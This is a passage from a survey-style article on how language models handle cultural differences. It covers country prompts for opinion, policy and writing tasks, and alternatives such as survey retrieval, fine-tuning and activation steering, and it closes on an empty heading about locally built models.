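The result for facts is also weaker than it looks. The prompt gave one fact for each of the four options and no reason to prefer any of them, so a model that kept its default choice wasn't ignoring an instruction. Models also shouldn't pick the local option every time, since plenty of people in West Java eat eggs for breakfast. The test does show that naming a place makes models much more likely to pick something from there, and that this works less well for places with little training text.

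### Food and conversation

Food also causes trouble in longer exchanges. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a test of eight models on nine subjects, including religion, currency, holidays and food. The researchers asked each model the same question about 170 countries and recorded its probabilities for every possible answer. They used these probabilities to calculate how many distinct patterns the answers contained and how strongly countries resembled each other.

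Most countries have their own currency, so currencies vary widely and show little resemblance between countries. Food should also vary widely, but with clusters of similar countries, because neighbors share ingredients and ways of cooking. All eight models instead treated food like currency. They seem to have learned a list of national dishes without the connections between them. Larger models did no better, but the largest had only 70 billion parameters, and the test included none of the leading closed models.

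80 people from 16 regions ranked the subjects by how much they expected answers to differ between countries. They also put national dishes near the country-specific end, close to currency. So the models' mistake is missing the similarities between cuisines, and a ranking by 80 people is fairly weak evidence of how similar they are.

In a second experiment, six models recommended recipes to a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user, based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. Across 1,200 conversations, the Llama models, which had also done well on the 170 countries, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Aya-8B improved only when prompted to ask about the user's background. Seven of the volunteers then read a sample of the conversations. They ranked the models much as the automated judge had, but found the recipes repetitive, with many clichés and small variations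 on one dish.

### When a person disagrees with the norm

A user may know the local custom and not want to follow it. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) built a test from such conflicts. For example, a guest at an Indian dinner is expected to wait for the host but would rather start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

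The models differed greatly. Mistral 7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the story preferred to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B allowed the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4 mini. Country affected the models' choices more than age or gender did. They chose the norm more often in most of Asia and in the Middle East and North Africa than in Western and Latin American settings. They also chose it more often for locals than for foreigners.

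A country label can stereotype the person asking. If a user in Delhi mentions being Indian as background, the model may treat it as evidence of what they want or owe to others. It may then hold them to Indian custom, while giving a British visitor with the same preference more freedom.

Differences between countries aren't necessarily a sign of stereotyping, because people's answers also depended on where the story was set. The researchers put 63 of these situations to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, and the country in the story was the best predictor of whether they chose the norm. But people agreed with each other least when the story was set in their own country. Locals may know of exceptions to a norm that outsiders miss.

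Models were poor at identifying which situations divide people. The best correlation between their uncertainty and people's was 0.24, for GPT-5.4 mini. Giving a model the participant's country, age and gender didn't reliably help it predict how often people would allow the preference. The average error fell from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen and from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo, but rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek. Apart from GPT-5.4 mini, the main tests used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The forced choice also prevented models from giving the obvious advice to ask the host.

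### When a rough national adjustment is still better

When a prompt names no country, the model still makes assumptions about the user. These are usually Western, and the user can't see them, so leaving the country out isn't necessarily safer. If a user in Ethiopia asks for breakfast ideas, a crude guess at a typical Ethiopian breakfast may be more useful than a suggestion of toast.

Simple arithmetic shows when this argument holds. If a model gives the same answer for everyone in a country, then

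average squared error = variance of people's answers + (model's answer − national average)²

Naming the country can reduce only the last term. Suppose people in one country mostly agree, with an average of 2 on the ten-point scale and a standard deviation of 1, and the default answer is 8. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 6.1 points. A country prompt that moves the answer to 4 cuts the typical error to 2.2, though the answer is still far from accurate. In the country split between 1 and 10, moving the answer from 8 all the way to the average of 5.5 would reduce the typical error only from 5.1 to 4.5.

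The gain is also an average, and replies get worse for some people. In the country where most people agree, someone whose own answer is 8 gets a reply that matches it exactly by default, but one that is four points off with cultural prompting. People whose views are more Western than their country's majority will often be affected this way, and they may be the ones who most want advice that doesn't assume they agree with their neighbors.

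A national adjustment is worth making when the country is far from the model's default, its people largely agree, and the model has nothing better to go on. Religion in Jordan meets the first two conditions. Everyday manners often don't, because models know too little about how societies differ on them. The last condition fails as soon as the user states a preference. If a guest says they want to start eating, that is better information about them than their nationality, so the model should mention the local custom and leave the decision to them.

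## Using cultural prompts in business and policy analysis

Analysts in companies and governments use language models mainly to estimate what a public or a market thinks, to recommend a course of action, to draft text for an audience, and to sort or summarize documents. Most tests of cultural prompting use survey questions, which resemble opinion estimates much more than the other kinds of work. Naming a country could correct something in each of them, but it always leaves something out:

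| Work | What naming the country could correct | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating opinion | A default that is too secular or permissive for the country | Recent events, and how opinion differs between groups |
| Recommending an action | Priorities, such as family duty against personal freedom | Law, budgets, institutions and interest groups |
| Drafting text | Tone, examples and assumptions about the reader | The history between the sender and the reader |
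| Sorting or summarizing documents | Misread local references | What a particular author meant |

Current models can often look up a law or last week's news on the web. That information comes from the search, not from naming a country in the prompt, so the analyst has to check it like any other source.

### Estimating what a public or market thinks

Companies now routinely prompt models to play customers and ask them what they would buy, according to *RealCompanion* (2026). Such a simulated panel can go wrong because it has the wrong mix of customers, or because the model misjudges how a given kind of customer answers. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, split the total error accordingly:

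real average − simulated average = Σ (real share − panel share) × real answer + Σ panel share × (real answer − simulated answer)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company uses a language model to simulate a panel of its customers. Half of the real customers live in the countryside, but only 20% of the simulated ones do. In reality, 60% of urban and 30% of rural customers would buy a new product, and the model overstates both figures by ten percentage points. The panel then predicts that 64% of customers would buy it (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40), although the true figure is 45%. Correcting the mix of urban and rural customers would lower the prediction to 55%. The remaining ten points of error come from the model overstating how many customers in each group would buy, and a better country prompt could reduce only this part.

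Consumer tests have given mixed results. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, found that models give unrealistic distributions of ratings when asked for a rating directly. They instead had each simulated customer react in words, then used software to compare the reaction with a reference statement for each point on the scale. Tigre and Souto report that, across 57 consumer surveys, GPT-4o reached 90.2% on a measure of how well the simulated results correlated with the real ones. But the simulated customers did not reliably reproduce real customers' differences by gender, region and ethnicity, and Maier and colleagues caution against using the method for such groups. The researchers work at PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

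Language models, at least older ones, also misjudge what people would pay. Brand and colleagues, whose work Tigre and Souto summarize, found that GPT-3.5's estimate for a projector built into a laptop was about three times what people would pay. GPT-4o's estimates were close to people's.

Simulated survey answers are less reliable for differences between groups than for overall totals, which is a problem for an analyst deciding which customers to target. Bisbee and colleagues compared real and simulated answers to an American election survey. In their statistical models, 48% of the estimated relationships differed significantly between the real and simulated data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. An analyst could therefore get the overall level of support for a policy right and still conclude that older voters favor it when they oppose it.

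None of these results shows whether naming Jordan in a prompt improves a forecast of what Jordanians buy. The cross-national study that Tigre and Souto review used World Values Survey questions, not purchases. In more than 70,000 simulated answers, adding a persona to the prompt barely improved the overall match, though it made a difference for a few questions and for groups with little data. Even a perfect match on values would leave out income, local prices, competing products and which shops stock the item.

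### Recommending a course of action

Policy advice is harder to test than opinion estimates because there is rarely a correct answer to compare it with. Researchers have instead changed only the country in a problem and checked whether the advice changes.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, had four models score two international proposals from 0 to 100. One was a shared digital customs platform and the other a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. Each prompt said that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the proposal, and everything else stayed the same. Each model scored every combination of proposal and backer ten times. Subtracting the average score with Chinese or Russian backing from the average with American or European backing gives these gaps:

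| Model | Score only | Score with a short justification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 20 |

In their justifications, the models tended to treat Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a security risk. Asking for a justification also changed the scores. It nearly halved the gap in Gemini's scores and created one in DeepSeek's, which had practically none before. An analyst who asks for reasons to make the advice more transparent may therefore also change it.

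Chupilkin notes that distrust of a backer can be relevant because it may affect whether a plan works. But a Jordanian ministry may not share the distrust in the models' advice. The experiment did not test whether a country prompt would make the advice reflect a Jordanian view of China.

Models' advice can also depend on which country receives it. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) reports that models often recommended less escalation and less intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain, and treats this difference as a bias. It could also be a sensible adaptation to each country's position, and the comparison alone doesn't show which it is.

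Models can also adapt too little. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets in Spain and Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek adapted only weakly to the country, even though the prompts included explicit information about it. According to the paper, this makes it doubtful that they are suitable for policy analysis that depends on a country's particular institutions. A model's country of origin did not reliably predict how it would divide the money, so a European government can't solve this by choosing a model from a particular country.

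Decisions by local experts provide a better standard. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with those of experts on homelessness policy, using scenarios from South Bend in the US, Barcelona, Johannesburg and Macau. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had models rank homeless people by how urgently they needed help, then compared the rankings with official scores and caseworkers' actual decisions. The correlation with the official scores was close to zero and sometimes negative. The rankings did not reflect local principles of fairness or caseworkers' discretion.

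For most policy work, the relevant law, budget and list of affected groups are probably more useful in a prompt than the country's name. For example, including South Bend's scoring rules might show a model how the city scores applicants, but adding "You live in South Bend" would not.

Average opinion is also a poor guide to whether a policy will succeed. Suppose 70% of a country mildly favors cutting a fuel subsidy, but truck drivers, who make up 2% of the population, are ready to block the roads. A model that perfectly matched the country's survey answers would still fail to predict the blockade. Models also do poorly on democracy and trust in institutions, which are often central to policy questions.

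### Advertising advice in Chinese and English

Multinational companies can ask a model the same question in several languages. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which covers 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, reports that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. The best-known study of how the prompt's language affects business advice is *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025).

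*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological tests in Chinese and English. Each model took each test 100 times per language, and the researchers reset it between runs. When tested in Chinese rather than English, the models put more weight on the group and less on the individual, and they explained people's behavior more by circumstances and less by personality.

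The researchers then asked GPT for advice on advertising slogans. The two options for an insurance company were "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." and "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance." GPT leaned toward the family slogan when asked in Chinese and the personal one when asked in English, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*.

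Lu and colleagues also tried adding a cultural prompt, "You are an average person born and living in China", to the English questions, and the answers moved close to those the models had given in Chinese. The researchers call this part of the work exploratory, but MIT Sloan advises companies that want to enter the Chinese market to use such prompts to get more relevant insights.

The evidence doesn't support that advice yet. It shows that a cultural prompt in English can reproduce the answer a model gives in Chinese, but not that either answer matches what Chinese customers want. A proper test would show both slogans to customers in China and the US and compare their choices with the models' recommendations.

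It is also unclear how general the language effect is. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that the original study used only two models and 4 to 12 questions per task. They ran similar tests on eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, with 30 to 60 questions in most tasks. Language made little difference overall, though it affected GPT's answers in two tasks and ERNIE's in one task and an additional test with pictures.

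Sun and Wang had to write their own questions because they did not have the originals, so this wasn't an exact repetition. They also asked the models to give reasons for every answer, which can change the answers, as the policy scores show. In one task they told the models in both languages to answer as an average Chinese person, which may have hidden an effect of language. They did not repeat the slogan test. The safest reading is that language affects some models on some tasks, so a company can't assume that asking in Chinese will give it a Chinese perspective.

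Writing a prompt in Chinese and naming China in it can have opposite effects. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* tested ChatGPT-4o with descriptions of a person with possible depression who lived in either China or the United States. The model rated the depression as slightly less severe when the message was in Chinese (66.7, compared with 68.2 in English), but slightly more severe when the person lived in China (68.6, compared with 66.3 for the US). It was also much more likely to recommend a therapist in English (81.2) than in Chinese (72.3), while the person's country had no significant effect on that recommendation. Someone who wanted advice suited to China would therefore have gotten different results by changing the language than by changing the country.

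### Drafting text for an audience

The best evidence on drafting comes from an experiment with people. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. While typing, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore.

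GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Indian participants still relied on the suggestions more than American participants did. On average, 53% of an Indian participant's text came from the model, compared with 42% for an American.

Indians and Americans wrote more alike with suggestions. The average similarity between their texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the same. The researchers also trained a program to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% for texts written without suggestions to 83.5% for texts written with them. For the emails, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, while always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

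Some of the convergence may be toward stock business English rather than American culture. Common suggestions for the email included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which would make any two emails more alike. However, the researchers found that suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than the reverse, though both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations).

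The changes in the descriptions are easier to interpret. Without suggestions, one Indian participant wrote about making biryani in the Malabar style and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. With suggestions, another praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". The content of the essays may have changed too, but the numbers are small. Sushi was the favorite food in three of the Indian essays written with suggestions and none of those written without them. The share of Indian public figures fell from 54% (13 of 24) without suggestions to 44% (16 of 36) with them.

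The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant. So Indian users had a good reason to accept suggestions that made their writing less distinctive. When Agarwal and colleagues say that Americans gained more efficiency, they mean per accepted suggestion.

The main experiment did not include a cultural prompt. In a preliminary check, adding "Give American suggestions" made little difference, which suggests that the default was already American. The suggestions became more Indian once the text mentioned something Indian. Naming India in the instructions might therefore have replaced Christmas with Diwali from the start, but it might not have brought back the Malabar recipe. Users often can't add such an instruction to a writing tool built into an email program, so the software company would have to add it and guess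 which culture each user wants to write in.

Readers' reactions matter more than similarity scores, but fewer studies have measured these reactions. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, Chinese and Vietnamese journalism students disagreed noticeably about the quality of news written by people but gave more similar ratings to news written by AI. AI-written news may lack the national features that divide readers, but the study did not measure the texts themselves. Neither experiment shows whether a country prompt makes a letter or an article work better for its intended readers.

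### Sorting and summarizing documents

When a model summarizes a document, it should represent the author's views, which may be far from the national average. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of a Jordanian women's rights group's position on divorce law and tells the model to answer as an average Jordanian. A country prompt that improves survey answers could make this summary more conservative than the document, and therefore less accurate.

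Giving the model background information about the country is more useful here than giving it a role. An analyst may need to explain that a certain phrase refers to a religious court, or that the government owns a certain newspaper, and can do so without asking the model to adopt anyone's values.

A default bias can affect this work too. In the early experiment with GPT-3, the model's output shifted the values in some texts toward American ones. Whether country prompts help is still an open question. Eren and colleagues caution against assuming that better survey answers carry over to policy work. They list tasks that still need tests, such as summarizing policy documents, sorting the positions of interest groups and comparing accounts from different countries.

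Such tests could build on the design of *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which gives models real bills from the Romanian Senate and compares their reasoning with the official memoranda that explain each bill. This is much closer to an analyst's work than a questionnaire is. But a memorandum explains why the government or a senator wants the law, so a model could match it closely and still overlook everyone who opposes the bill.

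For now, checking documents by hand is the safer approach. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) advise policymakers to verify a model's output against the original sources and to ask at each stage whom it has left out or misrepresented. An analyst could ask the model to quote the passage behind every claim, and could have a local reader sort a sample of the documents without seeing the model's labels.

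### One prompt for Jordan, Finland and Taiwan

Suppose an analyst at an international company has to describe public values in Jordan, Finland and Taiwan, and uses GPT-4o with the same country prompt for all three. The cultural map test by Tao and colleagues gives the distance between the model's answers and each public's:

| Country or territory | Default | Country named | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
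| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 | 0.20 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.23 | 2.24 | 0.99 |

The gain for Jordan and the losses for Finland and Taiwan cancel out. If the analyst knew when to use the prompt, the average distance would fall by more than half.

The analyst can see that naming Finland changes the model's answers a lot, but can't tell from the answers alone whether they moved toward Finns' actual views or away from them. General knowledge helps somewhat. Anyone who knows that Jordan is much more religious than the model's default answers suggest would expect the prompt to help there, and someone who knows that Finland is very secular might keep the default answers. Taiwan is harder, because the default answers are about as far from Taiwanese views as they are from the average country's, which gives no reason to expect the prompt to fail.

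Survey data would show whether the model's answers match Taiwanese values, but an analyst who has that data can report it directly and doesn't need the prompt for the questions the survey covers.

The best reason for analysts to use a model is to answer questions no survey has asked, such as what people think of a law proposed last week, but models have done worse on such questions. Tigre and Souto cite tests by Morris and colleagues in which simulated opinion came within about four percentage points of the real figure on a divisive question that pollsters ask often. On new questions about immigration, it was off by 9.8 to 18.2 points. Familiar questions may be easier because the training text contains the poll results.

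GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but analysts still face the same problem. The newer models that Daryani and colleagues tested still did poorly on Taiwan, and the test did not include Finland.

### Using a model to prepare questions

A model can still be useful when the analyst doesn't rely on its answers being right. For example, before a trip to Amman, an analyst could ask for ten reasons why Jordanians might object to a new insurance product. If seven are wrong, local people can dismiss them in a few minutes, and one of the other three may be something the company had not considered. Relying on the same wrong answers in a market forecast could cost the company a lot of money.

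Country prompts are also easier to use well here, because the model's answers only need to include possibilities that the default would miss, such as religious objections to charging interest, without estimating how common they are.

The main risk is that the analyst will assume the model's list is complete. Models asked to play members of a group tended to give a narrower range of opinions than real people, so the list may omit the most important objection. The analyst should therefore ask local people for their views before showing them the list. Otherwise the conversation may stay within the topics the model suggested.

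### A checking procedure

Some analysts will still want an estimate from a model, perhaps because a survey would take too long. The evidence suggests the following checks:

1. Decide in advance how large an error the decision can tolerate, and what result would rule the model out. Someone who has already seen a plausible answer will be tempted to relax the standard.
2. Choose ten or more published survey questions from the same country and on the same subject. Success on religion says little about trust in courts. Recent or little-known surveys are best, since the model is less likely to have learned their results.
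3. Put these questions and the new one to the model without a country, then with the country named in several ways. Ask for percentages, vary the tone, reverse the answer options, and use both English and the local language. Repeat each version, and include a placebo prompt with an irrelevant detail, such as a house number.
4. Compare the errors on the survey questions with the default's errors and with those of a simple substitute, such as a neighboring country's survey results.
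5. Repeat the test with at least one other model.
6. Ask local experts what they expect before showing them the model's estimate, and look into any large disagreement.
7. Report the whole range of estimates and the typical error on the survey questions.

In an invented example, a company wants to know whether most people in a country would support stricter rules on alcohol sales, and finds 12 related survey questions. The model's default answers differ from the country's survey results by an average of 27 percentage points, and naming the country in the prompt reduces the gap to 11 points. A neighboring country's survey results differ by only 8 points. The model therefore fails the test even though the cultural prompt improved its answers, and the company would do better to use the neighboring country's results.

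Suppose instead that the model's estimates are typically off by only 5 points when the prompt names the country, and that its estimates of support for the new rules range from 54% to 71%, depending on the wording. With a typical error, actual support could be as low as 49%. The company can report that a majority probably supports the rules, but it still needs a poll if the decision depends on majority support.

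Tigre and Souto suggest abandoning a simulated panel if different models rank groups of customers very differently (a rank correlation below 0.5). This is a sensible reason to stop, but agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because models learn from much of the same text and can share the same mistakes, as they did on everyday norms. Tigre and Souto therefore require data from real people before anyone trusts a panel.

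Their main test against such data also needs a supplement. For each group of customers, they calculate

slope = covariance of real and simulated answers / variance of simulated answers

A slope of 1 is ideal, and the suggested acceptable range is 0.5 to 1.5. But a model that overstates every answer by 20 points still has a slope of 1, because adding a constant changes neither the covariance nor the variance. Cultural bias often takes this form, with answers that are too permissive for nearly everyone in a country. An analyst should check the average error as well as the slope.

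Failing these checks is more informative than passing them. A model that can't reproduce known opinions on alcohol is unlikely to predict a new one, but one that reproduces them may have memorized the survey, and the new question may depend on something that happened last month. If the model fails, the analyst can use the neighboring country's data with a clear warning, pay for a small local poll, or report that the answer isn't yet known.

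## Alternatives to prompting: survey data, further training and steering

A cultural prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned about a country. Other methods add survey data to the prompt, change the model's parameters through further training, or steer the model by altering its internal activity while it answers. Anyone can paste survey results into a chat, but further training and steering require access to the model itself.

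### Survey results in the prompt

Software can look up survey results and add them to a prompt, which is called retrieval. Suppose a user asks how Egyptians would react to a law that lets teachers punish pupils more severely. The software compares this question with stored survey questions and adds the results for the most similar ones to the prompt. These results might show that 76% of Egyptians with an opinion called greater respect for authority a good thing in 2018, and 7% called it a bad thing. The model still has to infer from these figures how Egyptians would react to the law.

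Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested this approach on Llama 3 8B with 260 World Values Survey questions and 18 countries. For each question, they gave the model the country's answers to the five most similarly worded questions on the same topic. They scored how well the model matched each country's most common answers, with 100 as a perfect match. The average was 62.3 with no country named, 66.2 with the country named, and 67.3 with the country named and the five answers included. The last gain is small because large increases for some countries, such as 8.4 points for Bolivia and 7.2 for Thailand, were partly offset by decreases for others, such as 5.3 for the United States and 5.2 for Australia.

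There is more recent evidence from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* They express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate:

worth in respondents = average variance of one person's answer / model's average squared error

They asked Claude Fable 5.2 to estimate the results of American polls conducted after its training, and put real results from the same poll in the prompt:

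| Real results in the prompt | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3 questions | 38.5 |
| 10 questions | 45.3 |
| Half of the poll (about 29 questions) | 50.5 |

On a question that divides people 60 to 40, this improvement reduces the typical error from about 9 percentage points to 7. Combining Claude's estimates with those of twelve other models added the equivalent of only 1.5 more respondents, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

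The survey results have to be closely related to the new question. The strongest models' worth rose more than fivefold when the prompt included the results of a question from the same set, such as a rating of another politician. Without such a question, four strong models still gained 28% to 41%, but the other nine gained only 2% to 19%. Results from other pollsters' surveys in the same week hardly helped.

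Retrieval can't make up for questions that no survey has asked, because it can find only related results. *CORAL* (2026), a paper on retrieval across cultures, points out that rewriting or translating a search doesn't help if the relevant evidence isn't in the collection. Even complete survey data may not be enough, since Yao and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers barely predict their priorities in concrete situations.

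If a recent survey included the question, its result is usually more accurate than a model's estimate. For 44 repeated poll questions, the previous result was as accurate as a poll of 286 respondents, while the models on their own were as accurate as polls of 18 to 86.

Survey data may be more useful for estimating how opinion differs within a country. Bang and colleagues tried a simple correction:

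estimate for a group = real national result + (model's estimate for the group − model's estimate for the nation)

Suppose a national survey finds 40% support for a law, but the model estimates 55% nationally and 65% among young people. The model's national estimate is 15 points too high, so subtracting 15 points from its estimate for young people gives a corrected figure of 50%. This removes any error that the model makes equally in both estimates. For groups of Americans, the correction made Claude's estimates worth as much as answers from 116 members of the group, up from 27. Putting the national result in the prompt raised that number to 163.

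These gains may not carry over to other countries. Without real survey results in the prompt, even the best model's predictions were only about as accurate as a survey of 13 to 17 respondents on Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and a collection of global opinion questions. Across older surveys from many countries, adding real results improved the predictions of the two models tested by only about a fifth.

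### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning on survey answers changes the model itself, so the survey results don't have to be in every prompt. LoRA, a common method that needs relatively little compute, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used LoRA on models from different countries. They first compared three models with people's answers to one World Values Survey question, how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompts described 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. The researchers measured how many steps the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the group's distribution, and divided by nine so that the maximum distance is 1:

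| Model | United States | Slovakia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.288 | 0.249 | 0.173 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.348 | 0.286 | 0.436 |

None of the models gave answers that matched its own country's more closely than any other country's. Slovakia stands in for Poland, which was missing from the survey data. Qwen did worst on China because it mostly answered 7 or 8, while 52% of people there chose 1.

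The result for Gemma is doubtful because the table conflicts with the paper's description of the model's answers. The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every group, whatever the country. If so, its distance from China, where the average answer is 2.8, would be about 0.47, and the United States would be its best match.

The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik on the five groups it had matched worst, all American. The 1,180 training examples were these groups' most common answers to questions about subjects other than religion. Training took 14 minutes on one graphics processor and reduced the average distance for the five groups by 16.8%, from 0.342 to 0.284.

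But the training also changed the answers for other groups. The match improved for most Slovak groups and got worse for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, whose distance rose by an average of 50.2%. This is probably because training raised the importance of God in the answers for every group, which improves the match in religious countries and worsens it in secular ones. Over all 63 groups, the average distance rose slightly.

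Fine-tuning Qwen on its five worst groups, all Chinese, backfired and raised their average distance by 13.9%, although the match with Americans improved. Qwen is much smaller than Bielik, which may be part of the reason, but two models aren't enough to tell. The researchers tested only one question, so it's unclear whether either model got better or worse on subjects such as divorce or trust.

### Training a model on its own answers

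Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B generate about 13,000 survey-style questions, then answer each one both with no country named and as a person from each of the 18 countries. Whenever naming a country changed the answer, they kept the question and the new answer as a training example. This gave them 62,127 examples but used no new data about any country. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to respond more strongly or consistently to a country's name, but the user still has to name the country.

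With the same country prompt, the average score rose from 66.2 to 67.3, about the same gain as from adding five survey answers to the prompt. When the researchers also told the model to compare cultures while it produced the training answers, the score reached 68.0. The basic method raised Mistral 7B's score more, from 61.7 to 65.6. As a side effect, Llama's score on a mathematics test fell from 79.3% to 77.9%.

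Choosing the answers that changed was important, because training on answers that stayed the same with or without a country in the prompt worsened the match for Asian and African countries. But an answer can change in the wrong direction, so if a model has a stereotyped view of Finland, this method trains it on the stereotype.

A single model trained on all 18 countries scored slightly higher than 18 separate models (67.3 compared with 66.8). Training on several countries together might also have reduced the damage to Bielik's Chinese answers, though nobody has tested this on Bielik.

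### Training a model to notice when culture matters

A model should prefer Korean drinks when a sentence is about Korean traditions, but not necessarily when the sentence only says that someone is thirsty. *CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to make this distinction, using Naous and colleagues' fill-in-the-gap test for Arabic and a similar test for nine Asian languages.

Each training example has two sentences and two items. In "A representative Korean dessert drink ___", the model should prefer *sikhye*, a Korean rice drink, to espresso. In "Alone at home, drinking ___", it should give them equal scores. An item's score in the test is

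score = log P(item | sentence) − log P(item)

Subtracting the second term keeps an item from scoring high just because it is common in text. Training raises the local item's score above the Western item's when the sentence contains a cultural cue and penalizes any gap between them when it doesn't. Another penalty limits how far preferences in sentences without a cue move from the original model's.

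The bias score is the percentage of comparisons in which the Western item gets the higher score. Ideally, it would be 0 with a cultural cue and 50 without one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over ten languages:

| Method | With a cultural cue | Without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| Prompt giving the model a cultural background | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| The same prompt, plus a comparison with Western cultures | 36.9 | 42.1 |
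| CoCoA | 15.2 | 50.3 |

When there was a cue, the prompts hardly changed the bias score, while training cut it by more than half. Across four models, the average fell from 43 to 24.

This is a harsh test of prompting, however, because the sentence about a Korean drink already names the culture and the prompt only repeats it. Llama-3.1-8B is also a base model, so it may not treat the prompt as an instruction. That can't fully explain the prompts' failure, because they did no better on Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model. The results show that repeating a culture's name doesn't correct a preference for Western items, but they don't contradict the evidence that naming a country improves survey answers.

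Methods that only try to make a model treat all items equally worked less well. One of them, BiasEdit, lowered Llama's score for Korean sentences from 47.0 to 20.8 when they had a cue and slightly more, from 49.4 to 21.8, when they did not, because the model had come to prefer Korean items in both cases.

CoCoA had little effect on other abilities, with average losses of less than 0.4 percentage points on five general tests. Lee and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each language, but a single adapter for all ten languages worked nearly as well when given a cue (17.2). Without the cue, the single adapter leaned somewhat toward Western items (56.2).

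A target other than 50 could also be reasonable, since a Korean reader might expect a Korean drink even when the sentence has no explicit cue. The test compares local items only with Western ones, and it only involves filling gaps in sentences, so it doesn't show whether CoCoA would improve a letter or a story.

### Steering a model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, which determine the answer. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to these lists. This might work for culture, since *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that countries with similar internal representations in a model also tend to have similar World Values Survey answers, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.54.

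Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three small open models along the two axes of the cultural map. They turned the map's ten questions into 600 dilemmas, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. For each dilemma in the training half, they recorded the model's internal activity once with the secular option and once with the traditional one. The average difference gives a direction v, which they added to the activity h in four of the model's layers:

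h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward secular choices and a negative one toward traditional choices. The researchers found a direction from survival to self-expression values in the same way. Above an α of about 0.5 or 0.6, the answers stopped changing.

The main problem is that steering a model along one axis also moved it 72% to 81% as far along the other. Adding a country prompt reduced this to between 53% and 74%. A developer who wanted a model to give religion more weight would therefore probably also make it less tolerant or less trusting.

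Dang and colleagues note that the axes are also related in human data, with a correlation of 0.47 across countries. But this correlation doesn't fully explain the effect. If countries varied equally on both axes, a country one unit higher on the first would be, on average, only about half a unit higher on the second. The two kinds of values seem to be more tightly linked in the models than across real countries.

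Steering combined with a country prompt brought the models closer to the survey positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam than either method did alone. The distance between a model and a country is hard to interpret, because it compares the model's choices in dilemmas with people's answers to a questionnaire. When 65 Vietnamese people responded to both the dilemmas and the questionnaire, their two sets of answers were significantly related for only six of the ten topics.

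Steering can also make a model less accurate. Gemma's accuracy on 1,000 general-knowledge questions fell from 60.8% to 56.4% with steering, to 56.2% with a detailed country prompt, and to 53.0% with both. With both, Qwen lost about three points and Llama lost one or two.

### Whether locally built models do better

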